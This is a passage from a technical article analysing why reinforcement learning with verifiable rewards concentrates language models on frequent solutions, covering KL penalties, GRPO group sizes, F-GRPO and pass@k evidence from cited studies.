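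The theorem is correct, but it doesn't determine how often the trained policy will use A or B. When the two earn exactly equal rewards, every split between them gives the objective the same value, including one that drops B entirely. The final split therefore depends on where training starts and how it proceeds. If the rewards differed even slightly, with A earning 1 and B earning 0.99, the only optimal policy would be to use A every time.

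### What a KL penalty adds

A KL penalty of strength β breaks the tie. As noted earlier, the policy that maximises J − β KL gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y) e^(R(y)/β). Dividing the probability of A by that of B, treated here as single responses, and taking logarithms gives

log [π(A)/π(B)] = log [π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)] + [R(A) − R(B)]/β.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) bases its analysis on this formula. When the rewards are equal, the last term vanishes and the ratio of A to B stays at four to one for every positive β. The strength of the penalty affects only how often the policy fails. With β = 1, the optimal policy uses A 58.5% of the time and B 14.6%, and fails 26.9% of the time. With β = 0.2, the figures are 79.5%, 19.9% and 0.7%. In the paper's toy simulation, one correct answer was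 15 times as probable as another both before and after training.

As β approaches zero, the optimum approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the starting model with its wrong responses removed and the probabilities of the rest scaled up to sum to one. In the example, it uses A 80% of the time and B 20%. Dymetman proves that this model has the smallest KL divergence from the starting model of any policy that never fails.

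The paper with this result is titled *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, partly because GX-Chen and colleagues count a policy as diverse only if all high-reward responses have a high probability. If the reference model produces A a million times as often as B, the optimum preserves that ratio, and no choice of β will make B common. The abstract is right that this holds regardless of the algorithm, since it is a property of the optimum. But it means that training fails to correct an existing imbalance, not that training creates one or makes it worse. In the seating problem, B's probability would double.

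The KL penalty also does little to prevent concentration on one solution. A policy that uses A and B in a ratio of four to one and never fails has a divergence of 0.69, as calculated earlier, while one that uses only A has a divergence of log(1/0.4), or 0.92. With β = 0.001, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues call common, the penalties differ by only about 0.0002 points of reward. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, many recipes for reasoning models have no KL term, which leaves only the expected reward, and that is the same for any mix of A and B without failures.

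### When the rewards differ

If one response's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, the same formula with β = 0.001 multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by e^100, or about 10^43. With β = 0.04, the factor is only about 12, which would turn a ratio of four to one into 49 to one. Graded rewards can therefore concentrate probability severely even if the algorithm finds the exact optimum.

But the optimal policy can favour the less frequent response if its reward is higher. If B's reward were 0.1 higher than A's and β were 0.04, the optimal policy would use B three times as often as A. The two would be equally common if B's reward were higher by β log 4, or about 0.055. GX-Chen and colleagues propose a remedy, MARA, that uses reward bonuses like this.

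GX-Chen and colleagues also solve for the optimal policy under a forward KL penalty, which GRPO's penalty approximates. With this penalty, a reward gap changes the probabilities far less. If there are only two possible responses, equally probable at the start, with a reward gap of 0.1 and β = 0.001, the higher-reward response becomes 200 times as likely as the other. Under the usual reverse KL penalty, it becomes 10^43 times as likely.

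*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that the usual penalty prevents mode collapse, because at the optimum every response the reference model can produce keeps a probability above zero. That conclusion holds only if collapse means a probability of exactly zero, because a response with a probability of one in 10^43 will never appear in practice.

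*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) applies the formula to whole strategies, each with its own reward. Its bound implies that a strategy used in 10% of responses at the start will make up more than 99% of them if its reward exceeds every other strategy's by at least 6.8β. If a strategy's reward is its success rate and β = 0.001, a strategy that succeeds 70% of the time would displace one that succeeds 69% of the time, even if the model rarely used it before. This assumes that training can change how often the model chooses a strategy but not how often the strategy succeeds. If training could also eliminate the failures, both strategies would earn a reward of 1 and the gap would disappear.

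### When the model cannot represent the best policy

The optimum above is the best of all possible policies, but a real model can represent only some of them. Dymetman argues that this makes a small β dangerous. A language model can easily memorise one correct response, because it only has to make each token of that response nearly certain. To reproduce the filtered model, it would have to adjust its probabilities at every point where correct responses diverge.

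Suppose the model never fails when it uses only A, but fails 2% of the time when it keeps both solutions in a ratio of four to one. With β = 0.04, using only A scores 0.963 on the regularised objective and keeping both scores 0.956, so the objective favours dropping B. If the model could keep both without failing, that policy would score 0.972 and the objective would favour keeping B.

Dymetman illustrates the argument with a toy model that writes three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. The verifier accepts a sequence if its first and last tokens match, as they do in nine of the 27 possible sequences. The starting model succeeds about 35% of the time. The model in training takes only the previous token as input, so it has no direct access to the first token when it writes the last. Dymetman computed the gradient exactly, without sampling. With β = 0.2, the trained model gave 97% of its probability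 to 000, 111 and 222 combined. With β = 0.1, it gave 97% to 000 alone.

The model's short memory explains only part of this. A model that sees only the previous token can produce at most three of the nine sequences if it is never to fail. It could produce all three by choosing any first token and copying it twice, which would satisfy the verifier every time and stay closer to the starting model than always producing 000. The regularised objective is therefore higher for that policy, but gradient ascent failed to find it. Dymetman also reports that a model able to represent the filtered model exactly, and so not limited by memory, still collapsed when β was small. Starting from a solution found with a moderate β greatly reduced the problem, which suggests that the path of training was responsible.

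### How gradient ascent favours the frequent solution

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study this path. They argue that maximising expected reward leads to collapse even with perfect exploration and no noise. Their proof assumes that each possible outcome has its own adjustable score, or logit, and that a softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

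p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ e^(z_k).

Here z_i is the logit of outcome i. Raising one logit raises that outcome's probability and lowers all the others, and differentiating expected reward gives

∂J/∂z_i = p_i (R_i − J) = p_i a_i,

where a_i is the outcome's advantage. The logarithm of the ratio between A and B is z_A − z_B, so under gradient ascent it changes at the rate

p_A a_A − p_B a_B.

A and B have the same advantage, which is the failure rate, so each correct response raises its outcome's logit by the same amount on average. A is sampled four times as often as B, so its logit rises four times as fast. At the start, the gap between the two logits grows at a rate of 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.15, so the ratio of A's probability to B's begins to grow.

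To find out how far it grows, suppose for now that all failures are a single outcome W. Two quantities stay constant during training. The logits of A and B rise in proportion to e^(z_A) and e^(z_B), which implies that e^(−z_B) − e^(−z_A) does not change. The sum of the three logits does not change either, because the advantages average zero. If the logits start at the logarithms of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, the first constant is 1/0.1 − 1/0.4 = 7.5, and the product of the three exponentials is always 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.02. These two constants determine the split between A and B at any failure rate:

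| Failures | A | B | Ratio of A to B | B if the ratio stayed at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40.0% | 10.0% | 4 | 10.0% |
| 25% | 64.4% | 10.6% | 6 | 15.0% |
| 10% | 81.6% | 8.4% | 10 | 18.0% |
| 1% | 95.8% | 3.2% | 30 | 19.8% |
| 0.1% | 98.8% | 1.1% | 93 | 20.0% |

B's probability rises slightly at first, because B gains some of the probability that failures lose. Later it falls as A's rises, and by the time failures have fallen to 1%, B has less than a third of its original probability.

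The result is more extreme if the failures are spread over very many different wrong responses, each with its own logit. Each wrong response is so rare that its logit barely moves, so nearly all the improvement comes from raising the logits of A and B. When failures fall to 1%, A is about 370 times as likely as B, and B's probability is under 0.3%.

Lochab and colleagues derive the same drift for GRPO. The expected change in the log-ratio at each update is proportional to the advantage of a correct response times the difference p_A − p_B. When they trained a small softmax policy with three correct outputs, most of the probability ended up on the output that was most probable at the start. They and Dymetman therefore agree that all the optimal policies score equally on the objective, and the drift shows how training still selects one of them.

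Sinha and colleagues overstate how fast this happens when the rewards are equal. They describe the ratio as growing exponentially, but that requires the difference p_A a_A − p_B a_B to stay well above zero. With a 0/1 verifier, the advantage of a correct response is the failure rate, which shrinks as the model improves, so late in training the ratio grows only as the square root of training time. Cutting the failure rate by a factor of 100 increases the ratio about tenfold. The probability of B reaches zero only in the limit where the failure rate does, so a model whose training stops earlier will still produce B sometimes.

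### Does the algorithm matter?

According to Sinha and colleagues, collapse does not depend on the optimisation algorithm. A different update rule shows that it does. Let each new probability be proportional to

old probability × e^(step × advantage).

A and B have the same advantage, so the rule multiplies both by the same factor and their ratio stays at four to one. With a step size of 1, the first update raises A from 40% to 58.5% and B from 10% to 14.6%, while failures fall from 50% to 26.9%. The rule increases expected reward at every step until almost no failures remain, and B ends at about 20%, as in the last column of the table.

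Gradient ascent changes each logit by the outcome's advantage times the outcome's probability, whereas the multiplicative rule changes it by the advantage alone. Each multiplicative step is the exact optimum of a regularised objective in which the reference model is the current policy and β is 1 divided by the step size, so the ratio stays constant for the same reason as before.

The multiplicative rule is impractical for training a language model because it requires changing the probability of every possible response by a precise amount, including responses the model has not sampled. But it shows that expected reward alone does not force collapse. The drift comes from combining that objective with softmax logits and ordinary gradient steps. *FlowRL* attributes collapse to the reward-maximising objective, which is therefore an incomplete diagnosis, although changing the objective might still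 help. For example, Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each reward by how often its outcome occurs, which cancels the factor p_i.

A KL penalty changes the objective and adds a term to their formula for the drift, although they also state that the formula holds with KL regularisation provided that the objective remains expected reward. In the three-outcome example, the gradient of the regularised objective vanishes at only one point, where the ratio is four to one. Exact gradient ascent would eventually return to that point, even if A pulled far ahead on the way. With a small β this could take so long that the collapse would look permanent, which may have happened in Dymetman's experiment with the more capable model.

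### GRPO's division changes the speed

When the group is large, GRPO's average update for a prompt is the gradient of the success rate p, divided by √(p(1 − p)). With a single prompt, this multiplies the rate of change of every logit by the same number, so the policy passes through the same splits between A and B as it does under the plain policy gradient. The table above therefore applies to GRPO too.

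The policy does move through them faster, by a factor of 2 when half the responses are wrong and about 10 when 1% are wrong. Late in training, the ratio of A to B grows in proportion to training time instead of its square root. If a developer trains for a fixed number of steps, GRPO can therefore end with a larger ratio than it would without the division, but also with fewer failures. At any given failure rate, the ratio is the same with or without the division.

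This holds only for a single prompt in the idealised case. With several prompts, the division also changes the direction of the combined update.

### Turner and Einhorn's argument about the update

Turner and Einhorn (2023), in *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, had already suggested that the way policy gradient methods update a model contributes to mode collapse. In their example, a model completes "We had a" with either "wedding", which earns a reward of 1, or "party", which earns 0.5. The two words start out equally probable. Each time the model picks a word, the algorithm calculates the word's advantage as its reward minus the previous reward, then adds that advantage to the word's logit.

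Suppose the model picks "wedding" first, when the baseline is still 0. The advantage is 1, and the probability of "wedding" rises from 50% to 73%. If the model then picks "party", the advantage is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and the probability of "wedding" rises to 82%. Picking "party" again changes nothing, because the baseline is now 0.5. But the next "wedding" has an advantage of 0.5, which raises its probability to 88%. This can continue indefinitely, so one kind of rewarded event produces an unlimited total update.

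A commenter objected that the fluctuating baseline is not the real cause, and the algebra supports this. With an accurate baseline, "wedding" still has a positive advantage whenever "party" has any probability left, so the logit for "wedding" still grows without limit. Maximising expected reward leads to the same outcome, since "wedding" earns more, so the example alone does not show that training discards equally good answers. But the expected change in each logit under this rule is the word's probability times its advantage, as in Sinha and colleagues' result. With an accurate baseline, this rule produces the same drift towards A in the seating problem.

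Turner's alternative replaces the common baseline with a separate reward prediction for each word. Once the algorithm has learned the reward for "wedding", picking it again produces no further update. Each word's logit rises by a total equal to its reward, which leaves "wedding" at 62%. In the seating problem, the logits of A and B would each rise by 1, giving A a probability of 58.5% and B 14.6%. This is the optimum of the KL-regularised objective with β = 1. A remains four times as likely as B, and the model still fails 26.9% of the time.

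Einhorn compared PPO with the alternative method on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which a small transformer played against its own previous move. PPO quickly learned the best strategy, alternating between cooperating and defecting. The alternative kept a mixture of moves, but its results varied between runs and it may have been drifting towards choosing at random. Turner added that later evidence had made him think reinforcement learning from human feedback was less responsible for mode collapse in language models than he had believed when he wrote the argument.

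### What shared weights change

A language model produces solution A through thousands of token choices that all depend on the same weights, not through a separate logit for A. How strongly the idealised drift applies to it depends on how updates to different responses affect each other.

Even without shared weights, the result depends on whether each strategy or each text has its own logit. Lochab and colleagues describe each outcome as a cluster of responses with the same strategy, but in their proof they give each cluster a single logit. Suppose instead that every text has its own logit. If A consists of 400 texts and B of 100, and each text has a probability of 0.1%, then all 500 correct texts receive the same expected update, and the ratio of A's probability to B's stays at four to one. The drift favours individual texts that are probable, so A gains on B only if its typical text is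 more probable than B's.

An experiment by Sinha and colleagues suggests that sharing parameters can restore the drift. A policy moved through a grid towards one of two endpoints with equal rewards. There were 35 paths to one endpoint and seven to the other. If each path had its own logit and all paths started equally probable, the ratio between the endpoints' probabilities would stay at five to one on average. But the policy made a choice at each position, and many paths shared those choices. Under GRPO, almost every attempt ended at the endpoint with 35 paths, though chance differences between samples may have contributed.

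Shared choices have a similar effect in the seating problem. Suppose the model's first word commits it to method A or B, it chooses A four times as often as B, and each method succeeds half the time. This again gives 40% A, 10% B and 50% failures. At first, neither opening word has an advantage, because both are equally likely to lead to a correct answer. But the model samples A four times as often, so its success rate with A rises faster. The word that opens A then gets a positive advantage, so the model samples A even more often. If the opening word and the success of each method have their own logits, exact gradient ascent makes A more than 20 times as common as B by the time the failure rate is down to 1%.

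Sharing can also protect B. If both solutions involve the same arithmetic, an update that strengthens a step in A also makes B more likely to succeed. Suppose a fraction k of each solution's logit update carries over to the other. If we ignore the effect of failures, A's logit rises in proportion to p_A + k p_B and B's to p_B + k p_A, so the drift is 1 − k times as large as before and disappears when k = 1. But sharing can harm B through the displacement described earlier, when training penalises failed attempts that resemble successful ones.

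If the training set also includes seating problems with hundreds of guests, only B earns reward on them, and what the model learns there may carry over to smaller tables. If every training problem is small enough to solve by listing, expected reward gives no such reason to keep B, even though a user might later need it.

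## Small groups and the loss of rare correct solutions

The drift towards the frequent solution occurs even with an exact gradient. In practice, trainers estimate the gradient from a few responses per prompt, often eight, which puts rare solutions at further risk. If none of the eight uses solution B, B gets no credit from that update and may lose probability while A gains.

Suppose B is rarer than before. The model uses A 48% of the time and B 2%, and spreads its failures over many different wrong responses. In a group of eight samples, four are correct and use A, and four are wrong. If each solution and each wrong response has its own logit, GRPO raises A's logit and leaves B's unchanged. But the probabilities must still sum to one, and the four wrong responses were too improbable to supply much of A's gain, so B's probability falls too. If A's logit rises by 0.05, A goes from 48% to 49.2%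 and B from 2% to 1.95%. If one of the four correct responses had used B, B would still have fallen, to 1.99%.

### The chance of missing a solution

Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often an update misses a rare solution. Let t be the probability that a response uses it, and p the success rate. A response then uses the rare solution (probability t), is correct in some other way (p − t), or is wrong (1 − p). The chance that none of G responses uses the rare solution is (1 − t)^G. This includes the silent groups in which all responses are correct in other ways, with probability (p − t)^G, or all are wrong, with probability (1 − p)^G. Subtracting these leaves the chance that an update happens but misses the solution:

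(1 − t)^G − (p − t)^G − (1 − p)^G.

For p = 0.5 and t = 0.02 this gives:

| Group size | No response uses B | Silent group without B | Update that misses B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96% | 48% | 48% |
| 4 | 92% | 12% | 81% |
| 8 | 85% | 0.7% | 84% |
| 32 | 52% | under 0.01% | 52% |
| 128 | 8% | under 0.01% | 8% |

Middle-sized groups put B at the greatest risk because they nearly always cause an update but usually don't include B. Half of all groups of two cause no update, and a group of 128 usually includes B. With these probabilities, the worst size is six, where 86% of groups cause an update without including B. Rarer solutions are at risk over a wider range of group sizes. If B had a probability of 0.2%, a group of 128 would miss it 77% of the time.

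These percentages are per group. For a fixed number of responses, pairs would cause more updates that miss B than groups of eight would. For example, 1,024 responses make either 512 pairs, with about 246 such updates, or 128 groups of eight, with about 108.

Groups that miss B do not bias the average update either. For a single prompt, GRPO's average first step follows the gradient of the success rate at any group size, so the few groups that contain B make up for the many that don't. Small groups do add noise to the drift, and later updates tend to amplify it.

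### How chance picks a winner

Lochab and colleagues demonstrated this with a policy that chooses among 20 outputs, three of them correct. When the three start equally probable, the expected change in their relative probabilities is zero. But the model rarely samples them equally often, and the one it happens to sample most gains probability, which makes it more likely to appear in later groups. One correct output came to dominate in each of five runs. It was the same output in three of the runs, and each of the other two dominated once. When the starting probabilities were in the ratio 1.5 to 1.2 to 1, the most probable output came to dominate in all five runs, so chance seems to decide which output dominates only when the starting probabilities are nearly equal.

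Later samples can reverse an output's small early lead, so Lochab and colleagues probably go too far when they conclude that GRPO amplifies whichever output the first batch happened to favour.

Lochab and colleagues also describe a threshold at a probability of about 1/G, where G is the group size. A solution with probability t appears in a group with probability 1 − (1 − t)^G, which is close to Gt when t is far below 1/G. For groups of eight, the threshold is 12.5%. A solution with a probability of 10% appears in 57% of groups, one at 2% in 15%, and one at 0.2% in only 1.6%. Lochab and colleagues call the loss of a solution below the threshold irreversible, because the solution almost never gets credit while others keep gaining probability.

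The threshold is gradual, however, and the chance of recovery depends on how often training returns to the prompt. In ten passes through the data with groups of eight, a model writes 80 responses to each prompt. A solution whose probability stayed at 2% would have an 80% chance of appearing at least once, and one that stayed at 0.2% would have a 15% chance. A single appearance may have little effect, as the example above showed. But once A succeeds 99% of the time, 92% of groups of eight contain only correct responses and give no reward signal, so the prompt itself seldom causes updates that could harm B.

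### Testing whether middle sizes are worst

Plyusov and colleagues first tested their account in a simulation with 128,000 possible actions, 10,000 of them correct. The correct actions started with a combined probability of 63%, but nearly all of them had only about 0.006% each. After 1,000 updates, the total probability of correct actions had risen at every group size from 2 to 131,072. They also measured how much of the correct actions' original probability had survived. Most of it survived with the smallest groups, where the policy learned slowly, and with the largest groups, but not with intermediate ones. Only groups of 131,072 preserved nearly all of it throughout.

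In this simulation, the harmful middle range of group sizes extends far beyond the sizes used for language models. Even a group of 4,096 would miss a given ordinary correct action 77% of the time at the start. Plyusov and colleagues therefore warn against reading the range's boundaries as predictions for real models. The simulated objective also multiplies advantages by the sampled actions' probabilities, whereas GRPO uses probability ratios. The simulation therefore gives extra weight to actions that are already probable, and may exaggerate concentration.

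Their second test was a maze task in which only one sequence of moves, the shortest path, counted as correct. They trained a transformer with about 3 million parameters, first on example solutions and then with GRPO. Its pass@k for large k often fell early in training and later recovered. At the end of training, pass@256 was 67.3% with groups of four, 73.4% with groups of eight and 76.9% with groups of 128, with no dip at intermediate group sizes.

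The early fall cannot have come from losing alternative solutions, because there was only one correct sequence. In that case t equals p and the formula gives zero. A decline in pass@k therefore does not by itself show that a model has lost some of its solutions to a problem. The model may instead have become less likely to solve some problems at all.

In the third test, Plyusov and colleagues trained a real language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 39,000 mathematics problems with five group sizes and averaged the results over six mathematics benchmarks. They also collected 1,263 correct responses that were especially improbable under the original model and measured how much their negative log-likelihood rose during training. A larger rise means that these responses became less probable.

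| Group size | pass@1 | pass@256 | Rise in negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.9% | 70.5% | – |
| 2 | 36.2% | 75.0% | 0.19 |
| 4 | 36.4% | 71.1% | 0.44 |
| 8 | 37.3% | 64.1% | 0.68 |
| 16 | 38.4% | 67.5% | 0.66 |
| 32 | 39.2% | 70.1% | 0.52 |

Groups of eight did worst on both pass@256 and the rare responses, as the account predicts. But the good result for pairs may reflect slower learning, since pairs also had the lowest pass@1. A further run with groups of eight supports this reading, because lowering the learning rate by about a third raised pass@256 from 64.1% to 69.2% and pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.8%. The dip in pass@256 at eight therefore depends heavily on the learning rate. The significance tests in *F-GRPO* resample the evaluation responses and not the training runs, so they do not measure how much the dip might vary between runs.

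### F-GRPO

During training, nobody knows which correct solutions a group has missed. Plyusov and colleagues therefore use the group's share of correct responses, p̂, as a rough guide. A group with many successes is more likely to be reinforcing solutions that the model already finds often. Their method, F-GRPO, multiplies every advantage in the group by

(1 − p̂)^γ,

where γ is usually 0.5. The idea comes from focal loss, a method in image recognition that gives less weight to easy examples. In a group of eight, the multiplier is 0.94 with one correct response, 0.71 with four and 0.35 with seven.

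In large groups, GRPO's average update is ∇p / √(p(1 − p)), where p is the prompt's success rate. F-GRPO's multiplier of √(1 − p) changes this to ∇p / √p, the gradient of 2√p, so the implied objective becomes 2√p. The weight of a prompt with a success rate of 0.05 falls only from 4.6 to 4.5, while the weight of a prompt at 0.95 falls from 4.6 to 1.03. F-GRPO thus removes the extra weight that GRPO's division by √(p(1 − p)) gives to easy prompts and keeps nearly all the extra weight on hard ones.

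F-GRPO slows the updates that tend to concentrate probability on A, but it does not specifically reward B, because every correct response in a group has the same advantage, whether it uses A or B.

Plyusov and colleagues tested the multiplier on GRPO, on DAPO's wider clipping range (without dynamic sampling) and on CISPO, which limits the weight of each token's ratio. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B with groups of eight:

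| Algorithm | pass@1 without | pass@1 with | pass@256 without | pass@256 with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.3% | 38.6% | 64.1% | 70.3% |
| DAPO | 39.4% | 40.5% | 69.3% | 72.5% |
| CISPO | 39.5% | 39.5% | 73.2% | 76.8% |

On this model, F-GRPO with groups of eight did about as well on pass@256 as GRPO with groups of 32. The multiplier also raised average pass@256 by 0.3 to 8.1 points for all three algorithms on two other models. Average pass@1 never fell, but Plyusov and colleagues tried three values of γ and reported the one with the best pass@1.

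Lowering GRPO's learning rate enough to match F-GRPO's average reduction in the size of the advantages raised pass@256 by 5.1 points, compared with 6.2 points for F-GRPO. With a KL penalty, pass@256 was 72.0%, higher than with F-GRPO, but pass@1 was lower, at 37.2%. Much of the improvement in pass@256 therefore seems to come from restraining the updates in general. F-GRPO stands out more for its pass@1, which was the highest of the methods compared.

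Some evidence suggests that F-GRPO preserves different methods of solving a problem. A language model rated the variety of mathematical strategies in sets of eight correct responses, on a scale from 0 to 3. On AIME 2024, GRPO averaged 1.00 and F-GRPO 1.47, and F-GRPO also scored higher on the other three benchmarks. The two AIME comparisons covered only nine and eight problems, because a problem was included only if both models produced at least eight correct responses to it.

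### Two responses or 512?

*BroRL* (Liu, Lu et al., 2025) argues for much larger groups. It analyses one update of a policy over separate actions and divides the change in the total probability of correct actions into three parts. The first two parts come from raising the probability of sampled correct actions and lowering that of sampled wrong ones, and both increase the total. The third comes from unsampled actions and can be positive or negative. It shrinks as the group grows, so the total rises if the group is sufficiently large.

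Plyusov and colleagues use the same equations to show that the total probability of correct actions can rise while unsampled correct actions lose probability. When the sampled rewards sum to a positive number, the update also directly lowers the logits of unsampled actions. GRPO doesn't do this in a model with a separate logit for each action, because its advantages sum to zero.

Liu, Lu and colleagues tested large groups on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving after 3,000 steps with 16 responses per prompt. Continuing with 16 responses raised its mathematics score from 61.7 to 62.0 after 134 hours, while switching to 512 raised it to 62.6 after 98 hours and 63.0 after 174. With the larger groups, the hardware generated responses about twice as fast and dynamic sampling discarded fewer of them. At equal training time, the average advantage in pass@1 over more than 10,000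 problem instances was only a third of a percentage point. The experiment did not test sizes between 16 and 512, and the run with larger groups also used a higher learning rate and fewer prompts per step. The results support using large groups to continue training this model efficiently, but the experiment did not measure whether rare solutions survived.

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue the opposite in *It Takes Two*. In their view, GRPO contrasts right responses with wrong ones, and group size affects only how accurately it estimates that contrast. In their experiments, groups of two retained 98.1% of the performance of groups of 16, with an eighth of the responses and 21% of the training time.

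The mathematics of pairs supports the idea that two can be enough. A pair has one correct and one wrong response with probability 2p(1 − p), and its update is then half the difference between their score vectors. On average, again leaving out the division by length, the update is

2p(1 − p) × ½ × [∇p/p + ∇p/(1 − p)] = ∇p.

When GRPO uses groups of two, its update follows the gradient of the plain success rate on average, with no extra weight on very easy or very hard prompts. However, the gradient estimate is noisier, and many groups contribute nothing because both answers get the same reward.

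These two positions are partly compatible because the experiments had different aims. Wu and colleagues wanted to save computation, while Liu, Lu and colleagues wanted to improve a model that had stopped learning. When the total number of responses is fixed, the best group size for accuracy may lie between the extremes. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) divided 1,024 responses per prompt into groups of 4 to 128 and found the highest test accuracy at 32 for nearly every length of training. On the MATH dataset, the best size was mostly 64 and rose to 128 with larger budgets. *R3L* (2026) compared only 4, 8 and 16, and recommends 8 as a compromise between stable training and computation. In Plyusov and colleagues' experiment, 8 was the worst size for pass@256, so a group size that suits accuracy and limits computation may preserve rare successes poorly.

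Group size can vary between prompts. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) extends GRPO, Dr. GRPO and DAPO with an adaptive rule for allocating responses among prompts. If such a rule moved responses from easy prompts to hard ones, the hard prompts would have fewer silent groups, but a rare solution to an easy prompt would have fewer chances to appear.

### What the theory of separate actions leaves out

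In the calculations above, an unsampled solution gains or loses probability only through competition with other solutions. In a language model, training on A can also raise the probability of the steps that B shares with A. The formula would still give the correct chance that a group contains no sample of B, but B would not necessarily lose probability when that happens.

The gradients of real responses overlap considerably. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) examined the updates of a 4-billion-parameter model on grade-school problems. The responses in a group changed the parameters in only about two effective directions, whether the group had two, four or eight responses, although eight could in principle have produced seven. The model still learned faster with larger groups, because they gave a more accurate estimate of the useful direction.

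This overlap can also harm B. *Learn from the Gap* (2026) argues that similar responses in a group reinforce one another's updates and give common reasoning patterns too much weight. In the measurements on Qwen2.5-7B, the original model's rare correct responses lost probability on average at every group size. But those measurements tracked fixed texts, which can become less probable when the model changes its wording or format but still uses the same solution.

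## Evidence from many attempts at each problem

Many researchers avoid the difficulty of tracking fixed texts by testing whether the model can still reach a correct answer at all. They sample hundreds or thousands of responses to each problem and compare pass@k before and after training. Training nearly always raises pass@k when k is small. When k is large, both the results and the explanations for them conflict.

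### What a fall in pass@k implies

Suppose a benchmark has two problems, and a model solves the first 50% of the time and the second 2% of the time. The model's pass@1 is 26%. With 256 attempts at each problem, it is almost certain to solve the first and has a 99.4% chance of solving the second, so its pass@256 is 99.7%. Now suppose training changes the success rates to 90% and 0.1%. Pass@1 rises to 45%, but the chance of solving the second problem in 256 attempts falls to 23%, so pass@256 falls to 61%.

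If average pass@k falls, the success rate must have fallen on at least one problem, because pass@k on any one problem rises and falls with its success rate. If pass@1 rose at the same time, training made the success rates more unequal. Average pass@2 is exactly 1, minus the square of the average failure rate, minus the variance of the success rates across problems. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) prove in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* that for larger k the same two quantities set an upper limit on pass@k.

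### Base models that overtake trained ones

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared open models trained with GRPO and its variants with the same models before that training. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B, all without prior supervised fine-tuning. They sampled up to 1,024 responses per problem on two competitions, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, and usually 128 on larger benchmarks.

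The trained models did better with one attempt per problem (k = 1), but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming and in problems with images. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

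To compare algorithms, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 problems from the Omni-MATH collection with PPO, GRPO, DAPO, RLOO, ReMax and Reinforce++, using eight responses per prompt and no KL penalty. The results below are for 821 problems held out from training:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| PPO | 26.8% | 69.2% |
| RLOO | 28.1% | 69.2% |
| DAPO | 26.5% | 67.0% |
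| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| GRPO, 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After 150 steps of GRPO, pass@256 had fallen by less than one point, or about seven problems. By step 450 it had fallen by 5.2 points, or about 43 problems, so the length of training matters more here than the choice of algorithm. Poor transfer to new problems cannot fully explain the decline, because pass@256 also fell on the training problems, from 67.2% to 64.3%.

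There is much less evidence against PPO. PPO lost nothing on the held-out problems and 1.4 points on the training problems, and Yue and colleagues give results for longer training only with GRPO. Nearly all the evidence for their main finding comes from GRPO and related algorithms, though it is often quoted as a fact about reinforcement learning in general.

Two further runs tested possible remedies. Raising the group size from 8 to 32 improved pass@128, which is consistent with F-GRPO's results at the largest group sizes it tested, but this run was stopped early and had a lower pass@1. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse, whereas Plyusov and colleagues found that a KL penalty raised pass@256.

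Yue and colleagues also conclude that every line of reasoning in the trained models was already present in the base models. They say this partly because the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's responses, but they measured this on only two AIME problems. The overlap in solved problems is better evidence, though it has exceptions. In one section of a programming benchmark, the trained model solved one problem that the base model had missed, and failed four that the base model had solved.

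### Counting problems gained and lost

A small change in average pass@k can hide a large change in which questions a model solves. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) therefore compared the starting and trained models question by question. A question counts as gained if only the trained model solved it at least once, and as lost if only the starting model did. They allowed most models 4,096 or 8,192 attempts at each mathematics question and at least 1,024 at each question in other areas, but used 256 for OLMo-2.

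| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2 1B (mathematics only) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

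Losses exceed gains in every row, but the difference is not always convincing. If training had changed no success rates, a question solved by only one of the two models would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss. A split of 175 losses to 48 gains would then not be plausible, but one at least as uneven as Phi-4's 23 losses to 16 gains would occur about one time in three.

A model that fails a "lost" question 8,192 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to about 0.04% on it, so the solution may have become extremely rare without disappearing. The losses are also small compared with what the models kept. Even ProRL retained 93% of the questions that its starting model could solve.

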